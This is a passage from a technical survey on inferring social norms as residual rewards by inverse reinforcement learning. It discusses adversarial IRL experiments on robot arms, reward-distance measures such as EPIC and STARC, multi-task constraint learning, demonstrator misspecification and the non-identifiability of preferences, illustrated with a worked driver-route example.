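Glazer and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. As described earlier, they trained each expert on a known task reward plus a hidden norm about the arm's speed or the size of its actions. They then tried to learn the norm by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks in turn. One is an imitator, a policy that learns to behave like the expert. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not the imitator. They put the known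 task reward inside the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f + R_T) / [exp(f + R_T) + π(a|s)].

Here π is the imitator's policy and f is the learned residual. Since the formula already contains the task reward R_T, f only has to account for what R_T does not explain.

With one task and 60,000 expert trajectories, the imitator learned the norm. Glazer and colleagues then froze the learned residual f and trained a new agent from scratch on R_T + f, with the same task and target. The new agent always completed the task but didn't follow the norm. They found this on three tasks. For the speed norm, the correlation between the learned and true residuals was only 0.18.

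The next experiment used five targets within one task, such as five positions of a drawer, with 10,000 trajectories for each. New agents trained on the resulting residual came close to the norm on new targets, but not on other tasks. In the final experiment, the residual was learned from six tasks with five targets each and tested on a seventh. The new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true norm and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The learned residual's correlation with the true residual rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

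The table gives each agent's speed or action size as a share of the norm's target value.

| Residual used in training | Tested on | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| True norm | Unseen task | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Learned from six tasks | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Learned from five targets of one task | New targets, same task | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Learned from five targets of one task | Other tasks | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
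| None | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The residual learned from a single task did about as well on other tasks as no residual. The comparison is rough because the tasks in those two rows differ, but it provides no evidence that any of the norm transferred. The variety of targets seems to have mattered more than the number of trajectories, because the five targets together supplied fewer than the single-task experiment.

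Knowing the task reward also helped. Glazer and colleagues compared their method with one that learned each task's whole reward and also received demonstrations of the test task. Agents trained with this second method completed the test task only about two thirds of the time and moved even more slowly than agents without a norm. Subtracting R_T can therefore make learning much easier, even though it doesn't narrow the feasible residual set.

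### Why the single-task reward failed

Ambiguity about the reward can explain poor results on new tasks, but it doesn't explain the failure on the original one. Suppose the adversarial training had succeeded completely. The imitator would behave exactly like the expert, so the discriminator could only guess, and D would be 1/2 at every step. The formula then gives

f(s, a, s′) = log π_E(a|s) − R_T(s, a, s′),

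where π_E is the expert's policy. This is the residual, met earlier, that cancels the task reward. It is a poor description of a norm, but on the original task a soft-optimal agent with β = 1 that maximises R_T + f chooses exactly as the expert does. The new agent should therefore have followed the norm, however much potential shaping f contained.

The cause must lie in the learning process. One likely cause is that f was unreliable in situations that neither the expert nor the imitator visited late in training. The discriminator learns only from steps that one of them takes, so once both move at the target speed, nothing keeps f accurate for slow movements. A new agent begins by moving at random, so it meets situations where f may be wrong, and it can settle into a slow movement that f happens to reward.

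Another possibility is that no single version of f contained the norm. The imitator learned from a long series of changing rewards. One version might have rewarded faster movement and, after the imitator overshot, the next might have rewarded slower movement. These corrections together could keep the imitator near the right speed, although an agent trained only on the last version would go too slowly. Glazer and colleagues similarly warn that alternating updates give no guarantee about an agent trained from scratch on the final reward.

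The imitator and the new agent also weighted f differently. To stop a randomly initialised f from disrupting the task, Glazer and colleagues trained the imitator on

R_T + (R_T / R_max) f,

where R_max is the largest possible task reward. The imitator therefore almost ignored f until it had made progress on the task, whereas the new agent received the full R_T + f from the start. This may have contributed to the failure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they used the same weighting with several targets and several tasks, where retraining worked.

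Starting the new agent from the imitator's policy, with f held fixed, could distinguish some of these explanations. If the agent kept to the norm, f would be accurate near the expert's behaviour, and the problem would be reaching that behaviour from random movements. If the agent drifted away, f would be wrong even near the expert's behaviour.

Using several targets takes the arm through more situations, which would help if f was failing in unvisited ones. It also makes it harder for f to encode the solution to any one task. The formula above would require f to equal log π_E − R_T for every task at once, but the norm is the same in every task, and one function generally can't match all the tasks unless the state shows which task is being performed.

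### Measuring recovery

The correlation of 0.18 is weaker evidence of failure than the retraining experiment, because equivalent norms can have a low or even negative correlation. For example, the two quiet-zone norms that are equivalent at γ = 0.9 have a correlation of −0.38 if the four kinds of step are weighted equally.

| Step | Entry norm | Stay-and-leave norm | Either norm, shaping removed |
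|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | −9 | 0 | −2.475 |
| Staying inside | 0 | −1 | 2.025 |
| Leaving | 0 | −10 | −2.025 |
| Driving outside | 0 | 0 | 2.475 |

The last column uses a method by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Their distance, called EPIC, first replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

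where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. The table draws them uniformly. Raising a state's potential changes the original reward and the average by opposite amounts, so the shaping disappears. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 for the two quiet-zone norms. Without the adjustment, the same formula would give 0.83.

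A high correlation can be misleading too. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) reports both the correlation of learned rewards with the true task reward and the performance of agents trained on them. With one existing method, a learned reward for a simulated running robot had a correlation of 0.91, but the agent trained on it scored −256, while the demonstrations averaged 1,243. With the same method, a learned reward for balancing a double pendulum had an average correlation of only 0.43, yet the agent scored 9,290, almost as much as the 9,351 scored with a reward whose correlation was 0.999.

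Retraining is a more direct test, but it has its own errors. Gleave and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because the training algorithm performed badly, even if the learned reward was right. An agent may also succeed with a wrong reward. For example, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the program learns the order A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B. Poor training may have contributed to the failure in the single-task experiment, though the same algorithm did produce agents that followed the norm when given the true reward.

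EPIC doesn't require retraining or depend on the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by maximising the wrong reward, even in an environment it hasn't seen. The limit depends on how well the sampled steps cover those the agents would take. For 100 states and four actions, uniform sampling can multiply the limit by as much as 40,000, so it may be too loose to be of much use in practice.

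Because EPIC ignores the dynamics and draws states independently, it evaluates steps that can't happen, such as a robot arm jumping across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for relying on learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. This problem is especially relevant to residuals if Glazer and colleagues' f failed for the same reason.

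*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment's dynamics to define a family of distances between rewards. One version replaces each reward with the advantages it gives under a fixed reference policy, which removes shaping and averages over the outcomes of each action. It then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between them. In a given environment, a small STARC distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance guarantees that some policies would produce one. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC provides neither guarantee under their measure of loss, which considers all pairs of policies and not just optimal ones.

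Neither distance suits a residual on its own, because both ignore scale. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scale, shift and shaping as the changes that EPIC disregards because they preserve policies. That holds for scaling a total reward, but not for scaling only the residual. On the three routes, a learned penalty of 2 on A has a distance of 0 from the true penalty of 5. Yet with the smaller penalty, the total rewards are (8, 7, 0), so an exactly optimal driver takes A instead of B.

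Adding the task reward before comparing solves this problem. The total rewards (8, 7, 0) and (5, 7, 0) have a correlation of 0.92 and a distance of about 0.20, so the error becomes visible. Repeating the comparison with several new task rewards would also show whether the residual still contains part of the old task reward.

### Constraints shared across tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learned the norm as a constraint, also with known task rewards, and found a similar benefit from using several tasks. Their algorithm alternates between choosing the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert and training the learner to maximize task reward within that constraint.

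On one task, the algorithm recovered a speed limit and a boundary for a simulated four-legged robot. It considered only linear functions of the robot's speed or position, so it had to find only a few numbers. With random noise in the expert's actions, the algorithm no longer found the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

In the next experiment, the ant was in a maze whose walls it could walk through, at a cost for each step. The learner never saw the walls or the cost. From demonstrations of a single route, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the experiment's ten routes. Learning a separate constraint for each route and then averaging them, or taking the most severe value for each cell, didn't work either. Each constraint forbade places that its own expert had no reason to visit, and combining the constraints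 preserved many of these errors. When the learner used all ten routes together, it recovered most of the maze.

After one round of training, the learner already matched the experts' task performance and safety on all ten routes, but it recovered the walls only over later rounds. As with Glazer and colleagues' imitator, the learner behaved well before it had recovered the norm accurately.

Kim and colleagues consider full recovery an unrealistic goal. Their condition for identifying a constraint requires as many suitable experts as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for 100 states and four actions. They prove instead that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learner's violations and loss of reward are small on average over future tasks, though violations on a rare task could still be serious.

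Their algorithm gives the constraint a different weight in each task, which can be necessary. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that demonstrators who obey the same constraint may not share any reward penalty, even if the observer knows their task rewards. For the driver who may take A on at most 12% of trips, for example, the matching penalty rose from 3 to 6 when A's time saving did.

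They also tested this approach on simulated 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could enter certain cells. One comparison method was given each demonstrator's task reward and learned a single penalty to add to every task reward. It produced unsafe policies, as did the two methods that also had to learn the task rewards. Glazer and colleagues' experts maximised a sum, so this problem could not appear in their experiments.

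In a driving simulation, policies based on inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. Violations became much more frequent on a new task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new task, which is another instance of the scale problem.

Their own method doesn't use the task reward. It allows only policies whose average features, such as speed and distance from other cars, are a mixture of those in safe demonstrations. If each demonstration stays within a set of limits on expected costs, so does every mixture of them. The method therefore remained safe in their tests, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. This objection is fair, but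 no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions.

### Choosing the task reward as well

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) studies the case where an observer knows only what kind of reward the task has, for example that it depends on the distance to a goal. The algorithm learns a total reward from demonstrations, then searches among rewards of that kind for the one whose policy is closest to the demonstrated policy. It subtracts this task reward from the total and takes the remainder as the norm.

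This rule attributes as much of the behavior as possible to the task, but it may not find the true task reward even if the class contains it. Suppose the observer has correctly learned the route totals (5, 7, 0) and allows the task reward to be any multiple of (10, 7, 0). With β = 1, the rule picks a multiple of about 0.24. The driver often gives up three minutes to avoid A, so the best explanation in terms of time alone is that the driver cares little about time. The remainder is about (2.6, 5.3, 0), which has no penalty on A and still includes three quarters of the task reward. If an engineer added it to a new task reward of (0, 0, 5), the robot would take B, although only C serves the new task.

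The rule worked better in Jang and colleagues' simulations, where the norm and the task mostly concerned different things. In one, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees. The task reward depended only on the positions of the tray and the goal, so it couldn't represent a norm about tilting. From 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, the learned norm transferred to new objects, with success rates of up to 89.1%. Several methods that took a predefined task reward did much worse with the new objects.

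Jang and colleagues also measured how much the task reward leaked into the learned norm. Across 100 simulated reaching environments, the norms their method learned were almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while those from the other methods were highly correlated with it. Glazer and colleagues' correlations don't provide this useful check, though it is still a raw correlation and so depends on shaping. Jang and colleagues also ran the method on a real robot arm, which learned from demonstrations of carrying a bar and then carried a T-shaped object without tipping it. The demonstrations came from a policy they had trained with a constraint they wrote themselves, so the test did not involve a human norm.

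Xue, Chen and Gombolay reverse the problem. Their demonstrators share a task but pursue it with different strategies, and all perform it imperfectly. The algorithm learns one reward for the task and another for each strategy, keeping the strategy rewards small so that the task reward captures as much as possible. Agents trained on the learned task reward beat the demonstrators in three simulated domains. But Xue and colleagues correlated all the learned rewards with the true task reward, which doesn't show whether the algorithm recovered the strategies.

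### Populations with different goals

In the June 2026 preprint *Do as the Romans Do*, Chang, Kyi and colleagues look for norms in what different people's rewards have in common. Their example is pedestrians who cross a junction in different directions but all obey the crossing signal. The paper's method, GRID, divides each agent's total reward into a general part, shared by everyone, and a specific part.

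GRID takes the total rewards as given, either from a simulator or from earlier inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who knew the exact totals and each agent's task reward could find the norm by subtraction. GRID is for observers who don't know the task rewards, and the totals alone don't determine the norm for them, because adding any function of states and actions to the norm and subtracting it from every task reward leaves the totals unchanged.

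Adding a constant to the reward can change which behavior is optimal when an agent can end the episode early, so Chang and colleagues rescale the general reward to lie between −1 and 1.

For other functions, the answer depends on how the networks are built and trained. GRID uses a very small network for the specific parts and adds a training term that favours a large general part. In a synthetic test with three rewards, cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x, it recovered cos x as the general part, up to a constant. Without either measure, the general part fell to zero and the specific parts accounted for the whole of each reward. With the training term but a larger network for the specific parts, some of the cosine ended up in those parts.

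Even a small network doesn't remove the ambiguity. A general part of cos x + x fits the same totals when paired with specific parts of 0, −x and −2x, which are also straight lines. Choosing cos x as the general part is natural here because the agents' specific parts then average to zero. But real drivers' tasks may all share a goal, such as arriving quickly, and nothing in GRID would keep that goal out of the general part.

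The general reward was still useful for training. On a simulated motorway, three agents preferred different lanes but shared a reward for driving fast without crashing. An agent trained only on the general reward lasted 37.9 steps on average, compared with 33.0 for the demonstrators and 31.7 for an agent that copied their actions. It lasted just as long after further training to prefer a fourth lane, even though that training did not reward speed or safety.

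Chang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the total rewards would affect the result, and they leave learning directly from behaviour to future work. This gap is substantial because inverse reinforcement learning would give each agent's reward its own shaping and possibly its own scale, so GRID's estimate of the agent's personal tastes might include artefacts of the learning method.

### What the simulated norms leave untested

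Glazer and colleagues study norms that are unusually easy to observe. A target speed applies at every step, so every trajectory provides evidence about it, whereas many trips would provide no evidence about a rule that applies only when a pedestrian is present.

The norms also conflict little with the tasks. For example, an arm can close the drawer while moving at the required speed. The experts completed every task while following the norms, and so did most of the agents trained on residuals learned from several tasks. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much task reward the norm is worth. The driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues included such conflicts, and the learned penalties failed there.

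Glazer and colleagues also gave the learner exactly the task reward they had used to train the expert, so they didn't test how an error in that reward would affect the residual. Training on several tasks might remove an error that varied from task to task, but an error common to all the tasks would look just like a norm.

Human demonstrations are a harder test because people needn't maximise any sum of task and normative rewards. Xue and colleagues collected a few by having experimenters use a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm, which moved a kettle by pushing either its body or its handle. An agent trained on the shared task reward brought the kettle closer to its goal than the experimenters had. But the strategies were fixed in advance, and the score measured only the kettle's distance from the goal, so the experiment didn't test whether the algorithm had learned anything about how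 people think a kettle should be handled.

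## Is what remains after subtraction really a norm?

In the simulations, the experimenters wrote the norm and usually gave the learner the expert's exact task reward. An observer of real drivers knows neither the norm nor the exact task reward. The residual then contains everything that affects the driver's choices but is missing from the recorded task reward, and a norm may be only part of it.

### An unrecorded toll

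An error in the stated task reward passes into the residual. If the driver's task reward is R_T + δ and the observer subtracts only R_T, the observer infers R_N + δ. The whole feasible residual set shifts by δ, and observing more trips doesn't correct the shift.

Suppose route A, one of the three, has a toll that the driver values at 2 minutes and the observer does not know about. A's true task reward is then 8 instead of 10, so δ is −2 on A and zero elsewhere. If the driver's normative penalty on A is 3, a soft-optimal driver with β = 1 takes A on 11.9% of trips, as before. The observer again infers a penalty of 5, but 2 of that is the toll. If the driver is exactly optimal, a toll worth more than 3 minutes to the driver would explain the choice of B without any norm.

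The mistake affects behaviour when the toll or the task reward changes. If the city abolishes the toll and A now saves 4 minutes, the driver will usually take A, but a robot with the inferred penalty of 5 will usually take B. If the toll stays and an engineer includes it in the robot's new task reward, the robot counts the toll twice.

An error that differs between tasks can be worse, because the observer may mistake it for a change in the driver's sensitivity to reward. For example, a driver with a true penalty of 5 might face task rewards of (10, 7, 0) and then (13, 7, 0), with the toll of 2 applying only in the second task. The log-odds of B over A would then fall from 2 to 1, instead of to −1 as they would without the toll, and the two-task method would give β = 1/3 and a penalty of 9. A third task could reveal the error, since the log-odds would probably no longer fall in a straight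 line as A's time saving grows.

### Effort, habit, risk and belief

Effort has the same effect as a toll. If route A goes down a narrow street, and the driver would accept a drive 5 minutes longer to avoid the concentration it takes, the observer infers a penalty of 5 on A. Whether this penalty belongs to the task depends partly on how the task is defined, but few people would call it a norm.

Habit can produce nearly the same trips without a norm. A driver with no norm and β = 1 would take A on 95% of trips. Suppose this driver thinks about the route on only one trip in eight and otherwise takes B automatically. The driver then takes A on 95% of one eighth of trips, or 11.9%.

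A's travel time may also vary. If A is worth 15 when the street is clear and 5 when a lorry blocks it, and both are equally likely, its average task reward is 10. A very cautious driver who plans for the lorry treats A as worth 5. So does a driver who wrongly believes that A always takes five minutes longer than it does. An observer who uses the average of 10 will infer a penalty of 5 for either driver, though neither follows a norm. An observer who assumes the wrong β also adds a multiple of the task reward to the residual, as explained earlier.

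### The wrong model of the demonstrator

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward becomes misleading, under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

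Under the weaker standard, a reward learned with the Boltzmann-rational model has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. Under the stronger standard, the model is robust only to a wrong β. The model of an exactly optimal demonstrator is not robust to any misspecification under either standard.

These guarantees concern the total reward, and the weaker one can fail once R_T is subtracted. Suppose a driver takes the best route on 60% of trips, the second-best on 30% and the worst on 10%, regardless of how much their rewards differ. The true totals are (5, 7, 0). An observer who assumes β = 1 and sets B's residual to zero infers totals of about (6.3, 7, 5.2). B is still the best route, as the theorem guarantees, but the inferred residual is (−3.7, 0, 5.2), with a large bonus for C. If the next task has rewards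 of (0, 7, 3), a robot using this residual takes C, although B is best under the driver's true reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can lead to wrong optimal policies under nearly any model of the demonstrator. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In the small grid described earlier, an observer who assumed γ = 0.7 when the demonstrator's was 0.99 would put the minimum penalty at 2.499 instead of 0.195. However, the theorem requires the policies to be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies.

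*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. For example, the driver with a habit takes C on about one trip in 185,000, compared with one in 1,250 for the soft-optimal driver with a norm against A. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but with unlimited data the soft-optimal formula would turn it into a penalty of 5 on C, because the formula depends on the logarithm of each share.

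More realistic models of the demonstrator can reduce these errors. Skalse and Abate review work that builds risk sensitivity and other findings from psychology into such models. This includes experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which the error in the learned reward shrank as the model of the demonstrator improved. But Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of people will ever be completely right.

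### People who change their minds

A constant discount factor γ makes discounting exponential. In studies of human choice, hyperbolic discounting often fits better, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode.

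With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naïve person doesn't foresee this, buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees it and goes home without buying. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned.

An observer who knows these task rewards but assumes exponential discounting will wrongly infer that the naïve person has a norm in favour of joining a gym and another against using it. Buying and then going home is worth −1 at every discount factor, so the observer must add a normative reward of at least 1 for buying, assuming the norm doesn't apply to going home. With γ = 0.9, the observer values exercising at −16 + 27 = 11 for someone already at the gym, and so must add a penalty of at least 11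 for it. The sophisticated person appears to have a norm against the whole plan, with a penalty worth at least 8.9 at the outset.

Learning with the correct discount function avoids these inventions but still doesn't determine the reward uniquely. Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of naïve and sophisticated behaviour determine it up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. This form has no simple formula, unlike ordinary shaping, so one has to calculate the adjusted rewards backwards from the end of the task, for one particular set of dynamics.

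They then consider a person whose weight on the next step, relative to the present one, differs from γ. They show that in almost any task that must end within a fixed number of steps, for every reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in this person but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. So if an engineer wants a robot to respect the person's norms without copying the person's procrastination, even unlimited data on the person's behaviour doesn't determine what the robot should do unless the engineer restricts the residual.

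### Norms and systematic mistakes

All these cases share a more general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. They prove that every reward function fits every policy under some planner, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

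They describe three such degenerate explanations. In the first, the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. In the second, the person wants only to perform the observed actions and always takes the action with the most immediate reward. In the third, the person hates performing those actions and always takes the action with the least immediate reward. A further explanation reverses any sensible account, so that someone who seems to pursue a goal competently is trying to avoid it and failing every time.

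Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't exclude these degenerate explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both reward and planner. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the degenerate ones need little more than that, so they are close to the simplest available. The reversed account is about as simple as the original, provided the programming language is a reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations over the true one, because a sensible account must specify biases in detail and is therefore more complex.

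A known task reward that varies helps somewhat. If the driver takes A more often when A saves more time, and the norm and planner stay the same, the observer can reject both the driver who behaves the same way regardless and the driver who is trying to waste time. But one rival explanation survives any number of tasks. Let p be the driver's planner and M any alternative to the true residual R_N. Define a second planner by

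p_M(R) = p(R + R_N − M).

Then p_M(R_T + M) = p(R_T + R_N) for every task reward R_T. On the three routes, M = 0 describes a driver who has no norm but always judges route A to be five minutes worse than it is. This driver and the one with a penalty of 5 behave identically on every task.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Examples are that a norm doesn't apply to B and C, and that the driver knows how long each route takes. The second is often easy to defend for a commuter, but not for a tourist. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues did this in a separate step before learning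 the reward and met significant practical difficulties.

### Rules with conditions and exceptions

Even a residual reward without errors may be the wrong way to represent a norm. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives three reasons for not representing norms as reward functions. Rewards that depend only on the present state and action can't express norms about sequences of events, and reward functions are hard for people to interpret and can be hard to transfer to new environments. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little) adds that an agent with only a reward can't represent a conflict between norms or cite a norm to justify its choice.

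The usual reply is that a residual only needs to predict compliant behaviour. We can test both positions with a rule that has an exception. Suppose cars may not use A as a short cut unless the residents have put out a sign allowing it, which they do on one day in ten. The driver's penalty for using A is 5 without the sign and 0 with it, and β = 1.

| | Driver's share of trips on A | Prediction if the state records the sign | Prediction if it doesn't |
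|---|---|---|---|
| No sign (90% of days) | 11.9% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Sign (10% of days) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 20.2% |
| All days | 20.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% |

If the state records the sign, an ordinary reward expresses the exception perfectly. If it doesn't, the observer infers a single penalty of about 4.4, which predicts the correct share overall but the wrong share for each kind of day. An exactly optimal robot with this penalty would never use A, even with permission.

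Kasenberg and Scheutz would write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, next or eventually. Here the formula would be "always, if a car is on A, it has permission." They measure violation as the discounted number of time steps one would have to ignore so that the rest of the trip satisfies the formula. Given a list of norms, their algorithm infers a weight for each from how the demonstrator behaves when the norms conflict. The weights must add up to one, which fixes their scale.

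If "has permission" isn't among the recorded facts, neither a formula nor a reward can express the exception. To handle norms about sequences, the algorithm adds a record of each norm's progress to the state. The agent then minimises a weighted sum of violation costs, which is still a scalar objective, but on a richer state. Scheutz and Little likewise suggest reward machines, which change the reward as events unfold and can represent many norms that depend on history. The first objection is therefore to leaving history out of the state.

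The other objections hold up better. Suppose the residents replace the sign with a message on the driver's phone. A robot that knows the rule as "unless the residents permit it" only needs to learn that the message is a permission, while a robot that has learned one number for days with a sign and another for days without has to learn the new case from scratch. When the driver takes a patient to hospital along A without permission, a large enough task reward predicts the choice, but the total reward doesn't show that the driver broke a rule for a good reason.

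A learner that represents norms as explicit rules can still mistake a good way of doing the task for a norm. Scheutz and Little's learner treats an observed action as obligatory unless it has seen someone do otherwise in the same state, and treats unobserved actions as forbidden. They acknowledge that such an "obligation" may simply be the best action. In their supermarket simulation, demonstrations of walking to the shopping baskets produced obligations in 278 of 349 locations, although the simulation monitored only 12 norms, such as not colliding with people and not shoplifting. Most of those obligations must have come from people taking convenient routes.

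The learner avoided all violations in that test, as it was meant to. But from two complete shopping trips it inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. Someone who knew that the task was to leave with the food could explain the filled basket by the task alone, but would need another explanation for paying. Subtracting a task reward can therefore help separate norms from what the task requires, which the explicit method does not do. Scheutz and Little's experts had learned to obey the norms from a reward that included a penalty of 50 per violation.

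The reply about prediction is adequate for a robot that will face the same conditions as the driver, but robots often won't. A delivery robot may be exempt from the toll, handle narrow streets easily and have no habits. Its designer wants to keep only the norm, so they need to know how much of the penalty of 5 comes from it.

### Evidence from outside the demonstrations

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the same trips. The table lists the expected responses of drivers who avoid A for different reasons.

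| Reason for avoiding A | Uses A when nobody can tell | Objects when others use A | Returns to A when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm the driver accepts | No | Yes | The residents give permission |
| Fear of a fine | Yes | Perhaps | Enforcement ends |
| A toll | No | No | The toll ends |
| Dislike of narrow streets | No | No | The driver gets a smaller car |
| Habit | No | No | B closes for long enough |
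| A false belief about A | No | No | The driver learns the true times |

Data on how people behave when unobserved mainly identify their fear of sanctions. If a driver expects a 10% chance of a fine worth 50 minutes, the expected fine is worth 5 minutes, the same as the inferred normative penalty. An observer could compare trips made while the street's camera works with trips made while drivers know it is broken. If a driver still avoids A when the camera is broken, the fine can't be the only reason, but the driver may be avoiding the toll or the narrow street rather than following a norm.

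Having several demonstrators helps if their circumstances differ in a useful way. If drivers exempt from the toll showed a penalty of 3 while the others showed 5, the toll would account for 2, provided both groups hold the same norm. In Scheutz and Little's method, when a second demonstrator acts differently in the same state, the learner replaces the obligation with a permission to do either. This is sound only if everyone obeys the norms, as Scheutz and Little assume. If the second demonstrator is breaking a rule, the learner wrongly removes the rule.

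One can also ask people what their rules are. Lazzati and Metelli allow any statement that limits the possible rewards, even one that a single step is worth 80% of a whole trip, and each true statement can only shrink the feasible set. If a driver truthfully said that the norm concerns only A, that would fix the residuals of B and C. But people's accounts of themselves are not entirely stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Schuman and Ludwig in which question order changed how people assessed their own values, and a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

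Reactions to violations are the most direct evidence of whether something is a norm because, as Scheutz and Little note, people who break norms face blame and possible sanctions. A driver who avoids a narrow street because he thinks through traffic endangers the children there has reason to blame a neighbour for using it, but a driver who avoids it because he finds narrow streets tiring does not. Both drivers can have a residual of −5 on A, so a robot that knew R_N perfectly still couldn't tell which of them would object to its taking that route.
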